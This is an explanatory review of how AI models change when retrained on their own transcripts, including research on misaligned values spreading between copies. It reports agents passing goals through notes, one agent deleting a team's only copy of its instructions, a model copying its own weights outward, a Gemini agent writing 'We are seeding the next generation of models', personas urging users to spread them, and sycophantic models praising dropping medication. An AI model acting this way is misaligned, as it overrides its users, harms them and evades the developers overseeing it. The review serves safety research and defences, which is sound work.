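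Most traits stayed level or decayed. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score hardly changed, and in a longer test the trait lasted 20 generations without growing. Traits grew only in some runs with tiny datasets. With 24 seed examples, the lucky trait grew stronger when each generation trained on 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

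Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate what happens when model output ends up in web text. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. With Qwen3-32B, both bliss and misalignment grew when each generation trained on 30 documents, but stayed level or decayed with 50 documents.

Drift would explain the sensitivity to small datasets, but it has no preferred direction, and these traits fell more often than they rose. The likely reason is that each round of training restarted from the original model, which had little of these traits. A model trained on a few dozen examples copies its teacher imperfectly, and where the copying fails, it behaves like the original model.

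When Roe and colleagues repeated their amplified chat cases with new random seeds, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait again from the same seed model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 runs amplified it. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because they had chosen a number of seed examples close to the point at which the trait appears, so a retrained seed model often never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify. They also cite one earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained repeatedly on its own political documents.

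Retraining easily passes on traits that affect everything a model writes, but it can easily lose rare forms. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations on 50,000 passages each time, always restarting from the base model. They tracked 50 English sentence constructions in the output. With no filter on the training text, the rarest quarter of these constructions kept 32% of its original variety, measured as entropy, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "it was Mary who called" disappeared early, while plain subject-verb-object sentences survived. Irregular verbs became regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, though "went" mostly survived.

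Guo and colleagues attribute these losses to the model's bias towards simple patterns, which accumulates as it does in chains of human learners. Their sampling settings probably contributed too. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 and chose each token from only the most likely options that together reached 95% probability. If an ideal imitator used those settings in the mail example, the 60/30/10 split would become 65/28/7 after one generation. In the next batch of transcripts, C would fall outside the 95% and disappear, although no user had objected to it and nobody had decided to remove it.

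### Preference training and the starting point

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. In every pair, the preferred response came from the newest model and the rejected one from the original model. When each generation continued training from the previous one, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters became steadily luckier or more blissful across a wide range of settings, and some runs reached the extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. When each generation restarted from the original model, the traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second generation.

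A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let *d* be the difference between the newest model and the original in the log-odds of some answer, such as telling the user about a padded claim. Among pairs in which only one response gives that answer, the odds that it is the preferred response are e^*d*, although nobody has judged the answer itself. Training on the pairs adds *kd* to the log-odds of whichever model it starts from, where *k* depends on how long and how strongly the developer trains. After one generation the difference is therefore

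(1 + *k*)*d* when continuing, and *kd* when restarting

Continuing amplifies the difference for any positive *k*, while restarting amplifies it only if *k* is above 1. Suppose the original model tells the user 30% of the time, the seed model does so 40%, and *k* is 0.5. If the developer continues from each model, the share rises to 45%, 54%, 66%, 80% and 92% over five generations. If the developer restarts each time, it falls to 35%, 32% and 31% over the first three. The formula also fits the exception in the restarting runs, where the training was unusually aggressive, but it does not explain why the growth stopped.

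In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one model wrote the preferred responses in a seemingly neutral dataset and another wrote the rejected ones. After DPO on this data, a model's sycophancy tracked the log-ratio between the first model's sycophancy and the second's. Six related training methods had the same effect. This supports the idea that the gap between the two models drives the change.

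Continuing training from one generation to the next is not enough by itself to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues did this with imitation training on documents and found no clear case of amplification. In the chat experiments, continuing instead of restarting changed which runs amplified hopelessness, but not the overall pattern.

The DPO setup assumes a constant preference for the newer model's output, and no user or reward model compared the outputs. Real users might enjoy a little optimism but tire of a lot, in which case their preference would reverse before the trait reached its maximum. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a constant preference, but not how often users would have one. A developer could create the same preference without asking users, by routinely marking the current model's answers as better than an older model's.

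Amplification usually damaged the text. In the run that amplified luckiness with 24 seed examples, the last generation of models scored close to the maximum for luckiness and wrote little except emojis. Amplifying misalignment reduced the documents to short, repetitive insults. With DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed fairly high, but in a representative run the average sentence had become very short by the fourth generation.

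Roe and colleagues regard this trade-off as a natural deterrent, since amplifying a trait is self-defeating if it ruins the model. Their own sycophancy runs weaken the argument, because the amplified models praised plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils in fluent, if repetitive, prose. The deterrent would be even weaker in the mail example. A model that moves from 30% to 90% B only has to write one ordinary message more often than another, which shouldn't make its sentences worse.

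### Selection with a reliable check

Guo and colleagues compared keeping all the text that passes from one generation to the next, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the best 70%. They chose the best 70% by having a larger model score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. They then measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures.

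| Filter | Start | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell. Discarding text at random made no significant difference, so the benefit came from what the third filter selected. That filter was less effective at preserving rare forms, and irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without a filter. A developer who filters mail transcripts for clear writing might get clear writing in every generation and still lose resolution C.

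A stricter check can make a model much better. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 4B on 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, such as rearranging stacks of blocks or pushing boxes through a maze. A program checked each solution. To produce each new generation, they trained the current model further on the valid solutions from all generations so far. After five generations, the model solved roughly three times as many puzzles in two domains and five times as many in the third. Later models also found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in the blocks puzzles, while the original model's plans mostly stopped at 20.

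Most of the improvement came from the check that filtered the training solutions. In the blocks puzzles, the original model solved 52 of the 1,000. The fifth generation solved 154 when trained with the check and 79 without it, even though the unfiltered version trained on 4,017 solutions and the filtered one on only 356. Corrêa and colleagues continued for up to ten generations and saw no sign of collapse. They tested the models on the same puzzles that supplied the training data, so the gains may not carry over fully to new ones. However, the model had to find every solution itself.

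Corrêa and colleagues also prove that imitating only the valid solutions is a form of reward training. Give each solution *y* a reward *R* of 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. Reward training then moves the weights in the direction of the average of

*R* ∇ln *p*(*y*)

where ∇ln *p*(*y*) is the direction that makes solution *y* more probable fastest. Invalid solutions contribute nothing, and what remains is the imitation update on the valid ones. (The proof covers solutions from earlier generations too, with suitable weights.) A developer who discards transcripts for any reason is therefore rewarding whatever the remaining ones have in common. Corrêa and colleagues see a safety risk here, because a reward that nobody wrote down could work against a model's safety training.

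The experiments' own procedure shows how such a reward could arise. When the researchers had several valid solutions to one puzzle, they kept the one with the shortest plan. That is sensible for moving blocks, but with the padded expense claims, a preference for the shortest adequate transcript would favour the copies that said nothing.

### Selection by users' reactions

A program can check whether a plan works, but in most conversations the only evidence is how the user reacts. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this case over a much longer period than the other experiments. Small Qwen3 models did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training changed a small set of extra weights, which carried over to the next day. The 127 completed runs lasted from two weeks to a year.

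In the first experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters bought products in a simulated online shop. The runs were meant to differ only in the choice of judge. The table gives average scores out of 100 on purchases the models had not practised.

| Judge | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | 23 |
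| None (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly, to around 50 after a week, and then lost most of the gain. In a separate year-long test, models that judged themselves with the help of users' comments ended at an average of 5, well below where they had started. A model trained on true outcomes for the same year ended at 61. None of the four designs for the extra weights, some of them meant to protect earlier learning, prevented the decline.

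Kongsilp then trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions and made the simulated users more lifelike. Some of them now thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left without buying anything. The second version of the model mistook some of these thanks for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night, each having learned from one to three of these misread conversations. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs came close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Very few of their lessons were wrong. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome runs, but Kongsilp did not test whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

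The results were worse when users could not see the outcome. In a customer-service test, the assistant had to change bookings and orders in a database that customers could not see. The reader interpreted customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, because the customers didn't know anything had gone wrong. Over 30 days, models with 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. Even training on true outcomes lowered the completion rate to 13%. About three-quarters of the successful conversations concerned airlines, and the models got better at airline tasks but worse at the rest.

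Some features of the experiments limit how far they apply to a large assistant. The models were tiny, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase instead of searching until time ran out. The self-judging runs also included second attempts and some preference training, so the judge was not the only difference between them and the true-outcome runs. Each model learned from few transcripts, so one misread thank-you could dominate a night's training. Pooling transcripts from thousands of users would dilute an isolated mistake like that, but it would not help if most users thanked the assistant after the same failure because they hadn't noticed it.

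### When users learn from the model

In all these experiments, the users' opinions stayed fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model and its users change each other's opinions. The model learns opinions from its users and repeats them to other users, who mistake it for an independent source. The users then count some of their own opinions twice, and the model learns the resulting opinions.

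In the mathematical version, *n* users and a model all try to estimate a quantity. The model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If *n*λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong value. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this. The threshold applies to questions that have a true answer, and the choice between A, B and C may not have one.

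Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents that began with different opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, a model posing as an expert read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the agents revised their views. On all four topics, the group ended close to one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result held across eight runs.

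The agents in the simulation only read text and updated their stated beliefs, without any retraining. The simulation is therefore a better guide to copies that read shared notes than to a model trained on the copies' transcripts. If each mail copy read a summary of how the others handle padded claims, and treated it as expert advice, the disagreement might disappear before the developer collected any transcripts.

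Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in WildChat, using about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know what caused the drops.

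### Whether any study began with disagreement

Qiu and colleagues' agents disagreed at the start, but they represented users, and nobody trained a model on their conversations. Hodel and West (2025) ran the closest retraining experiment, in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and fine-tuned each copy on a different random portion of the same human-written text. In every round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, divided it equally among them and retrained each copy on its share. They then measured how well the models predicted unseen human text.

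A single model did best only in short runs of two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average, and the single model deteriorated quickly. Replacing 10% of the model output with original text in each round helped, but increasing the number of models helped more. Training one model on everything corresponds to pooled retraining, so Hodel and West's results are weak evidence against pooling. But their copies differed only in which passages they had read and did not hold opposing positions. Hodel and West also kept the copies separate throughout, so the experiment never required reconciling a disagreement in one set of weights.

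| Study | Trait or skill | Start of each generation | Filter | Anchor data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, chat imitation | Seven traits | Mostly restart | None | None | Mostly level or decaying |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | Three traits | Mostly restart | None | None | 12 of 270 restarting trials amplified |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Four traits | Continue | Newest model's answer always preferred | None | Strong growth in two traits, moderate in one, minimal in one |
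| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Same traits | Restart | Same | None | Mostly no growth |
| Guo and colleagues | Language structure | Restart | None, random 70% or best 70% | None | Sentence structure held up only with the best 70% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Planning | Continue | Valid solutions, shortest plan | None | Solved puzzles more than doubled in five generations |
| Kongsilp | Shopping, customer service | Continue | True outcome, the model or users' reactions | None | Lasting gains only in the shop, with true outcomes |
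| Hodel and West | Predicting human text | Continue | None | None or 10% | Several models outlasted one |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | Opinions | No retraining | None | None | Opinions converged on an extreme |

Roe and colleagues come closest to studying values, but each of their models began with one trait and no organised rival to it. Their results therefore address whether a shared tendency grows, but not whether a 10% minority survives alongside a 60% majority. The Alice and Bob experiment did train a single model on opposing behaviours, but only for one generation. Repeating it for ten generations, with some runs restarting and others continuing, would test the question directly and take fairly little compute because the model is so small.

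## Whether copies could pass their values on through transcripts

The effects described so far don't require a copy to intend them, but a copy might also write something in order to influence later versions. In experiments in 2026, copies passed goals on to other copies through notes and messages. Some ChatGPT users have also spread prompts that an AI persona wrote to bring back more personas like itself. There is no good evidence yet that any model has deliberately passed a value on to the next one through training.

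### Mallen's argument

Alex Mallen set out the main argument in 2025, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. (Redwood Research studies AI safety, and "memetic" spread is the spread of ideas by communication.) The argument has four premises:

1. Some copies, in some situations, come to hold long-term values that the developer did not intend.
2. Such a copy can achieve more if later copies share its values, so it has a reason to influence them.
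3. Something the copy writes reaches later copies.
4. Enough of those copies adopt the values and pass them on in turn.

If all four hold, these values become more common than expected from their initial frequency. In the mail example, one copy in a hundred might come to care about rooting out fraud everywhere. It would achieve more if other copies cared too, so it has a reason to recruit them. A copy that only prefers to stay silent about its own user's claims has no such reason.

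The first two premises concern what a copy values, so they apply both to written memory and to training on transcripts. Whether the last two hold depends on how values are passed on, and Mallen's case for them is mostly about written memory, such as stored notes, shared code and workplace chats. In his example, a model dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Its copies usually act on this only in trivial ways, but occasionally one saves a prominent note that makes later copies more inclined to act. The concern might eventually grow strong enough that copies secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

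Mallen also says that frequent retraining on recent conversations and code could spread values. He called the whole risk "currently speculative" because nobody had seen a clear example or knew which medium the values would spread through.

### Why transcripts are a harder channel than notes

A note in a shared memory store can affect every copy that reads it. By contrast, if a model perfectly imitated its training transcripts, one transcript among 10,000 about padded claims would change its probabilities by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

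A copy that reads a note saying "always report padded claims" may follow it, but a model trained to imitate the note becomes more likely to write it. Reporting padded claims spreads only if the transcripts also show copies doing it, or if learning to write the note happens to change how the model acts.

Mallen adds, however, that in reward training, where people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour, a copy has no intended way of sending knowledge to later copies. It would have to game the training process, perhaps in coordination with other copies, and even then it is unclear how well a specific conclusion would get through. Imitation training could be more open to messages, because a developer who wants the next version to remember what the copies learned might fine-tune it on their records for that purpose.

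Even with imitation, a copy's values become more common only if something gives its transcripts extra weight. Its wish to influence its successors does not do this by itself. Suppose 1% of copies go looking for fraud and so handle three times as many padded claims as the others. If the next model learns the habit as a whole, as the Alice and Bob model learned whole characters, the share of copies that look for fraud rises from 1% to 2.9%, 8%, 21% and 45% over four generations. The share would rise just as fast if those copies searched out of thoroughness, with no thought of later versions.

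### Whether deployment favours such values

One critic of Mallen's argument replied that selection during deployment is probably weaker and more benign than selection during training. Reinforcement learning before release already selects strongly for whatever behaviour scores well. If that has not produced power-seeking values, the critic argued, milder selection among written notes is very unlikely to do so. The critic accepted that this reasoning is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent such values during training but did nothing about them afterwards.

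The critic also expected careless work and the gaming of tests to spread before any ambitious plan. Notes that bring quick benefits should outcompete notes that serve a distant goal, partly because they go through more rounds of selection. A note selected for helping with six-month projects goes through only two rounds a year.

The reply was that an ambitious value need not win such a competition from the start. It could arise later from an unusually ambitious task, or from a copy reflecting on its own values. Deployment also gives a copy more reason to think about its successors, because they may continue or undo its project, whereas almost nothing a model does in a training exercise matters once the exercise ends. The critic agreed that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment, but still doubted that any text could give current models ambitious values while their weights stay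 fixed.

That last doubt applies to notes but not to retraining, which changes the weights. The claim that selection in deployment is benign also looks doubtful when users do the selecting, since in the experiments on user approval it favoured false reassurance and flattery. But those are ordinary faults, as the critic would expect, and neither required a copy to plan for the next version.

### Agents that keep learning

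*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* extends Mallen's argument to agents that keep learning after release. It is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, who argue that a current model can influence copies in other conversations only indirectly, by persuading people to pass on its text. Agents that learn on the job could influence each other directly, through shared memory or even shared weight updates. An early example is Claude Code agents that work on the same task and read the same instruction file.

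In the essay, the spread of values between copies adds to other kinds of value change. For example, a copy might pick up an unwanted goal in one kind of situation, reason its way to a more general version and then pass that version on. Text records of what an agent has learned are easier for people to inspect, but also easier for the agent to copy. Even so, Subramani and colleagues worry more about shared memories that people cannot read.

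A follow-up to Mallen's essay, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), describes ambitious long-term goals as "sticky". It treats shared context as an existing channel for spread and training during deployment as a speculative one. Spread need not be deliberate, since a copy may continue a bad habit it sees in shared code. The follow-up's observed case is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This suggests that an odd trait can spread among copies through public posts, but it is not evidence that any copy intended it.

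According to the follow-up, consistently hostile goals are quite unlikely to spread for now, because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during deployment.

### Goals passed on through notes

Das, Tay and colleagues ran the most direct test of the written-memory premises in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026), using pairs of agent sessions. In the first session, a system prompt gave the agent an unwanted goal, or values that might lead to one, but the agent lacked the means to act. In the second, another agent had a neutral prompt, an unrelated task and the means to act, and it could read the first agent's notes. In one scenario, the first agent came to regard a folder of documents as a security risk but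 could not delete it. The second agent read the first agent's note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

Across 20 scenarios, the second agent carried out the action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. When the prompt described only values, the second agent did so in 18% of runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never did so in control runs in which the first agent had a neutral prompt.

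The 18% is the more relevant figure, because no instruction in those prompts mentioned the goal or told the agent to pass it on. It does not estimate how often this would happen naturally, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour for each model and scenario, and they arranged the opportunity to act. Some prompts also came close to suggesting the method, such as one that described an agent that keeps working notes on what an environment permits, "because environments like this one recur".

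Notes can also outlast the model that wrote them. In a scenario where an agent copies its own weights to an outside machine, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own earlier notes in one of eight runs, but on notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini in five of eight. If a developer gives a new version access to the old version's notes, the new version could therefore pick up a goal from them without any training.

In a longer test of ten cases, many notes still worked after 100 sessions of unrelated tasks. Three of the most harmful notes stopped working, one of them after a later agent recorded a warning that the stored instruction was malicious. Such corrections are a reason to doubt that a harmful value would be adopted by enough later copies to keep spreading.

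### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that came with instructions to pass them on. They used a language model to write and improve these ideas over many rounds. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages. The software then wiped their conversations, so an idea could survive only in files the agents had saved. Some ideas lasted ten meetings in a row.

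Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and how well they spread depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on a love of whales but no ideology that the researchers classed as misaligned. In tests of ideas that asked agents to perform an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, an agent passed the idea on in 55% of meetings if it had saved the text in a file that became part of its system prompt, and in 17% if it had saved the text elsewhere. The rate was lower mostly because the agent didn't bring the idea up.

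If an agent passes an idea on with probability *p* at each meeting, and meets *m* new agents, it produces an average of *pm* new carriers. The number of carriers grows when *pm* is above 1. Each agent therefore needs to meet about two others if *p* is 55%, and about six if *p* is 17%. The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same from one carrier to the next.

Ideas often changed as they spread. One began as a case for American dominance and ended up as a note about agents' dependence on common computer hardware and the Linux operating system. It still spread, but it no longer served the original value. Instructions to copy the text word for word prevented much of this change. Mallen's argument requires later copies to hold the same value as the first, as well as pass on its text.

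In one run about the welfare of AI systems, a Gemini agent that had begun with ordinary instructions told another agent that their ideas would survive in future training data, and wrote, "We are seeding the next generation of models". Papadopoulos and colleagues did no retraining, so the message shows only that a model can write about training as a way to reach its successors. They describe the overall risk as real but currently limited. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread ideas in this way, but none were very successful.

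### Spiral personas and the users who carried them

The nearest case outside the laboratory involved users of GPT-4o. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described a recurring pattern. After long conversations, a user would report that the model had "awakened" as a persona, often with a mystical interest in spirals and its own consciousness. The user then posted the persona's writing online, often at the persona's suggestion. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April.

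The texts included "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", longer records meant to restore one particular persona. Others were manifestos, many with the stated aim of entering the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they produced the intended kind of persona about half the time.

The reports show that users can carry a persona between conversations that have no shared memory, and between models from different companies. They don't show how often this happens, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern. They also don't establish that the personas planned it. Lopez thought the pattern had most likely emerged mostly without deliberate planning.

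A commenter objected that the account neglected users' beliefs. Someone who thinks an AI is conscious and in distress might post its messages out of misguided kindness, and it is hard to predict which texts will spread without knowing why people share them. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the personas had also encouraged self-importance in many users.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the pattern of text reproduces, not the persona. A persona could sincerely want only friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads because it gets people to post. Spreading through training doesn't require intention either, since any later model trained on the posts would learn from them. Douglas predicted that distinct variants would develop for different channels, and said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would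 be evidence against strong selection. Adaptation through training should be slow, because a new model takes months, while a new prompt gets a response within minutes.

### Whether the personas reached the weights

A seed works by entering a model's context, so GPT-5's response to one is not evidence that earlier personas had changed its weights. Any model that can play many characters might respond to a detailed description of one. If the posts had changed the weights, the model would adopt the persona without a seed more often than the same model trained without the posts. Lopez's observations are, if anything, evidence against such a change. GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas unprompted, and the phenomenon declined after OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, although OpenAI restored it within days. But most of the posts were only a few months old, so it was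 too early for a fair test.

OpenAI could also train on the conversations without anyone posting them, unless the user had opted out, and a user devoted to a persona might well rate its replies highly. Lopez's reports do not show whether OpenAI trained on any of these chats, or what a later model learned from them.

Some evidence suggests that training on text about AI can change a model's choices. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding text about misaligned AI to a model's initial training data. On questions related to the added documents, the model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, up from 45%. The researchers deliberately increased the amount of such text, so the result does not show what a few scattered manifestos would do. It does make the training route more plausible, because the added text affected what the model chose and not just what it wrote about.

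An older persona, Sydney, may offer a better way to look for the effect. Sydney was the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its system prompt leaked online. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 stories that 12 models wrote with an empty system prompt, the original Sydney prompt, or just the sentence "You are Sydney". That sentence doesn't describe the character, so any consistent resemblance to the original Sydney in the stories written with it would have to come from what the models learned in training.

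## Checks a developer can apply to each update

A developer can catch many unwanted changes before releasing an updated model. But most available checks test for bad behaviour, so they can all miss a shift from one defensible answer to another. To detect such a shift, the developer has to count how often the model gives each answer before and after the update, and someone must then decide which answer the model should give.

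### Screening transcripts before training

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the software needs only a written description of the trait. It records the model's activity with and without the trait, averages each set of recordings, and takes the difference between the two averages as the vector.

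To screen a transcript, the developer compares its answer with the one the current model would give. *Concept Influence* gives the score as

**v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)]

where **v** is the persona vector, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer in the transcript, *y*′ the model's own answer, and **a** the activity that each produces. A high score on dishonesty predicts that training on the transcript will make the model more dishonest. If the copies that wrote the transcripts have the same weights and the same context as the model doing the scoring, the scores should average zero. An average well above zero in the selected pool would then suggest that the selection favours the trait.

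The researchers tested such scores on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of it raised a conversation score from 38 to 67, but also a score for "evil" from about 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then used a simpler version of the formula, without *y*′, to pick out the safest 5% of the data. Training on that 5% gave the same conversation score but an evil score of 0.8.

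The full formula took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, the simpler one took 57 seconds, and influence functions, which use gradients, took about 20 minutes. At the full formula's speed, screening two million transcripts would take a little over three days.

The method is less accurate when the subject of the training data has little to do with the trait, as with mathematical mistakes and evil. It also failed on the false-fact datasets of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. The vectors registered similar levels of dishonesty in both versions of each falsehood, although one version misaligned the model more. The developer also has to choose the traits in advance, and a standard list might not include "goes behind the user's back", the trait that matters most for reports to the finance office.

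### Limiting what each transcript teaches

When a user complains, part of the complaint may apply to everyone and part only to that user. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have the model split each follow-up message into separate points and label each one:

- **Fix**: something every valid answer to the original request needed, such as a factual correction
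- **Spec**: a compatible improvement that a valid answer could omit, such as an analogy from cooking
- **Null**: anything that gives no reliable direction, such as a request for an unrelated poem

Feedback points labelled Fix train a small set of extra weights that changes the model's default behaviour. Points labelled Spec train a separate set, which checks each finished answer and may propose a specific change only if something in the request or the answer supports it. When Qwen3-8B labelled points from real conversations, about 19% were Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null, so most feedback gave no reason to change the default.

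After training on real feedback, Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test rose from 82.6 to 86.4. Imitation, preference training, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' method of learning from follow-up messages each left the score slightly below the untrained model's. Kleine Buening and colleagues reported gains from their method, and the results may differ because the two groups used different conversations and settings. In a separate test with simulated users, two rounds of selective training raised a general score from 49.2 to 53.1 and then 54.9, while two rounds of imitation raised it to 50.1.

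Training required fewer resources than the imitation and preference methods did, which needed rewritten answers. Once in use, the model has to check every answer, though it rewrote fewer than a fifth of them.

Labelling is the least reliable step. A separate judge model found 15 to 17% of the labels on real feedback unsupported, and rated only half of that feedback fully usable, compared with 97% of simulated feedback. Labelling is harder when the feedback involves contested values. For example, the complaint "You should have told me about that claim" is a Fix if every competent assistant would have spoken up, and a Spec if silence was also acceptable. The model assigns the label itself, so its existing view of A and B influences how widely the complaint changes its behaviour.

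### Labelling the cause during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training transcripts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and omits it when the model is deployed. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training on the transcript changes the weights less. Suppose the model reports padded claims to the finance office 10% of the time, but 95% of the time when told that its operator wants such reports. By the formula for imitation training, a transcript in which the model reports the claim (answer C) then raises C's logit with a strength of 0.05 instead of 0.9.

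Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this with conflicting transcripts in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the trained model always answered in French. Adding a matching instruction to the French half instead made the model answer in Spanish.

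A label can therefore turn a mixture into a single answer. If the developer labelled every C transcript in the mail example, the default split would move towards 67/33/0. This is reasonable if the operators had asked for reports, because the label restores context that the transcripts lost. Otherwise, the label is false and the developer has decided to remove C.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets made them cause far less of it, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. The method requires only one extra sentence per transcript, but that sentence has to describe the behaviour. A similar sentence that didn't mention it had no effect. A companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, and the model kept most of the playfulness but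 almost none of the brevity. In one case, an instruction that drew out a trait too strongly pushed the model in the opposite direction.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that the technique only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Inoculation can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. A system prompt that forbids reports to the finance office might therefore trigger them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returned most with the prompts that produced internal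 activity closest to that of the training instruction. A developer could rank its customers' system prompts by this measure and test the closest ones first.

### Character training between updates

Character training uses curated demonstrations of how the model should and should not behave. A developer can include these demonstrations in every update as anchor data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training but does not measure how well it protects a model's character when the transcripts train the model toward different behavior.

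Helpful examples did not fully repair the insecure-code models. Like other anchor data, the examples need to cover the conflict in question. The main burden is writing them, which for a contested case includes deciding what a good answer is.

### External checks before release

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most complete sets of checks on a real product, a customer-service assistant that handles complaints for a food-delivery company in seven regions. Over five updates, a 31-billion-parameter model learned from its own failures and gradually replaced GPT-5.4.

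An outside model inspects the assistant's conversations around the clock, without seeing which model wrote them, and a separate review confirms each failure. The system then works out whether the model was at fault or a tool or an instruction was. Only the model's own errors lead to training, and each training example stops at the first wrong decision. Before release, the new version handles 559 simulated cases that stay the same for every candidate. The simulator records whether a refund was actually made, whatever the assistant told the customer. The release score is

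*S* = ½ [share of cases passed + (100 − share of conversations with a confirmed fault)]

A retrained model must score at least as high as the version currently deployed. The developer then compares it with GPT-5.4 on live traffic, and a person approves the release.

Over the five updates, the rate of confirmed faults fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The pass rate rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, but that lead is not statistically significant.

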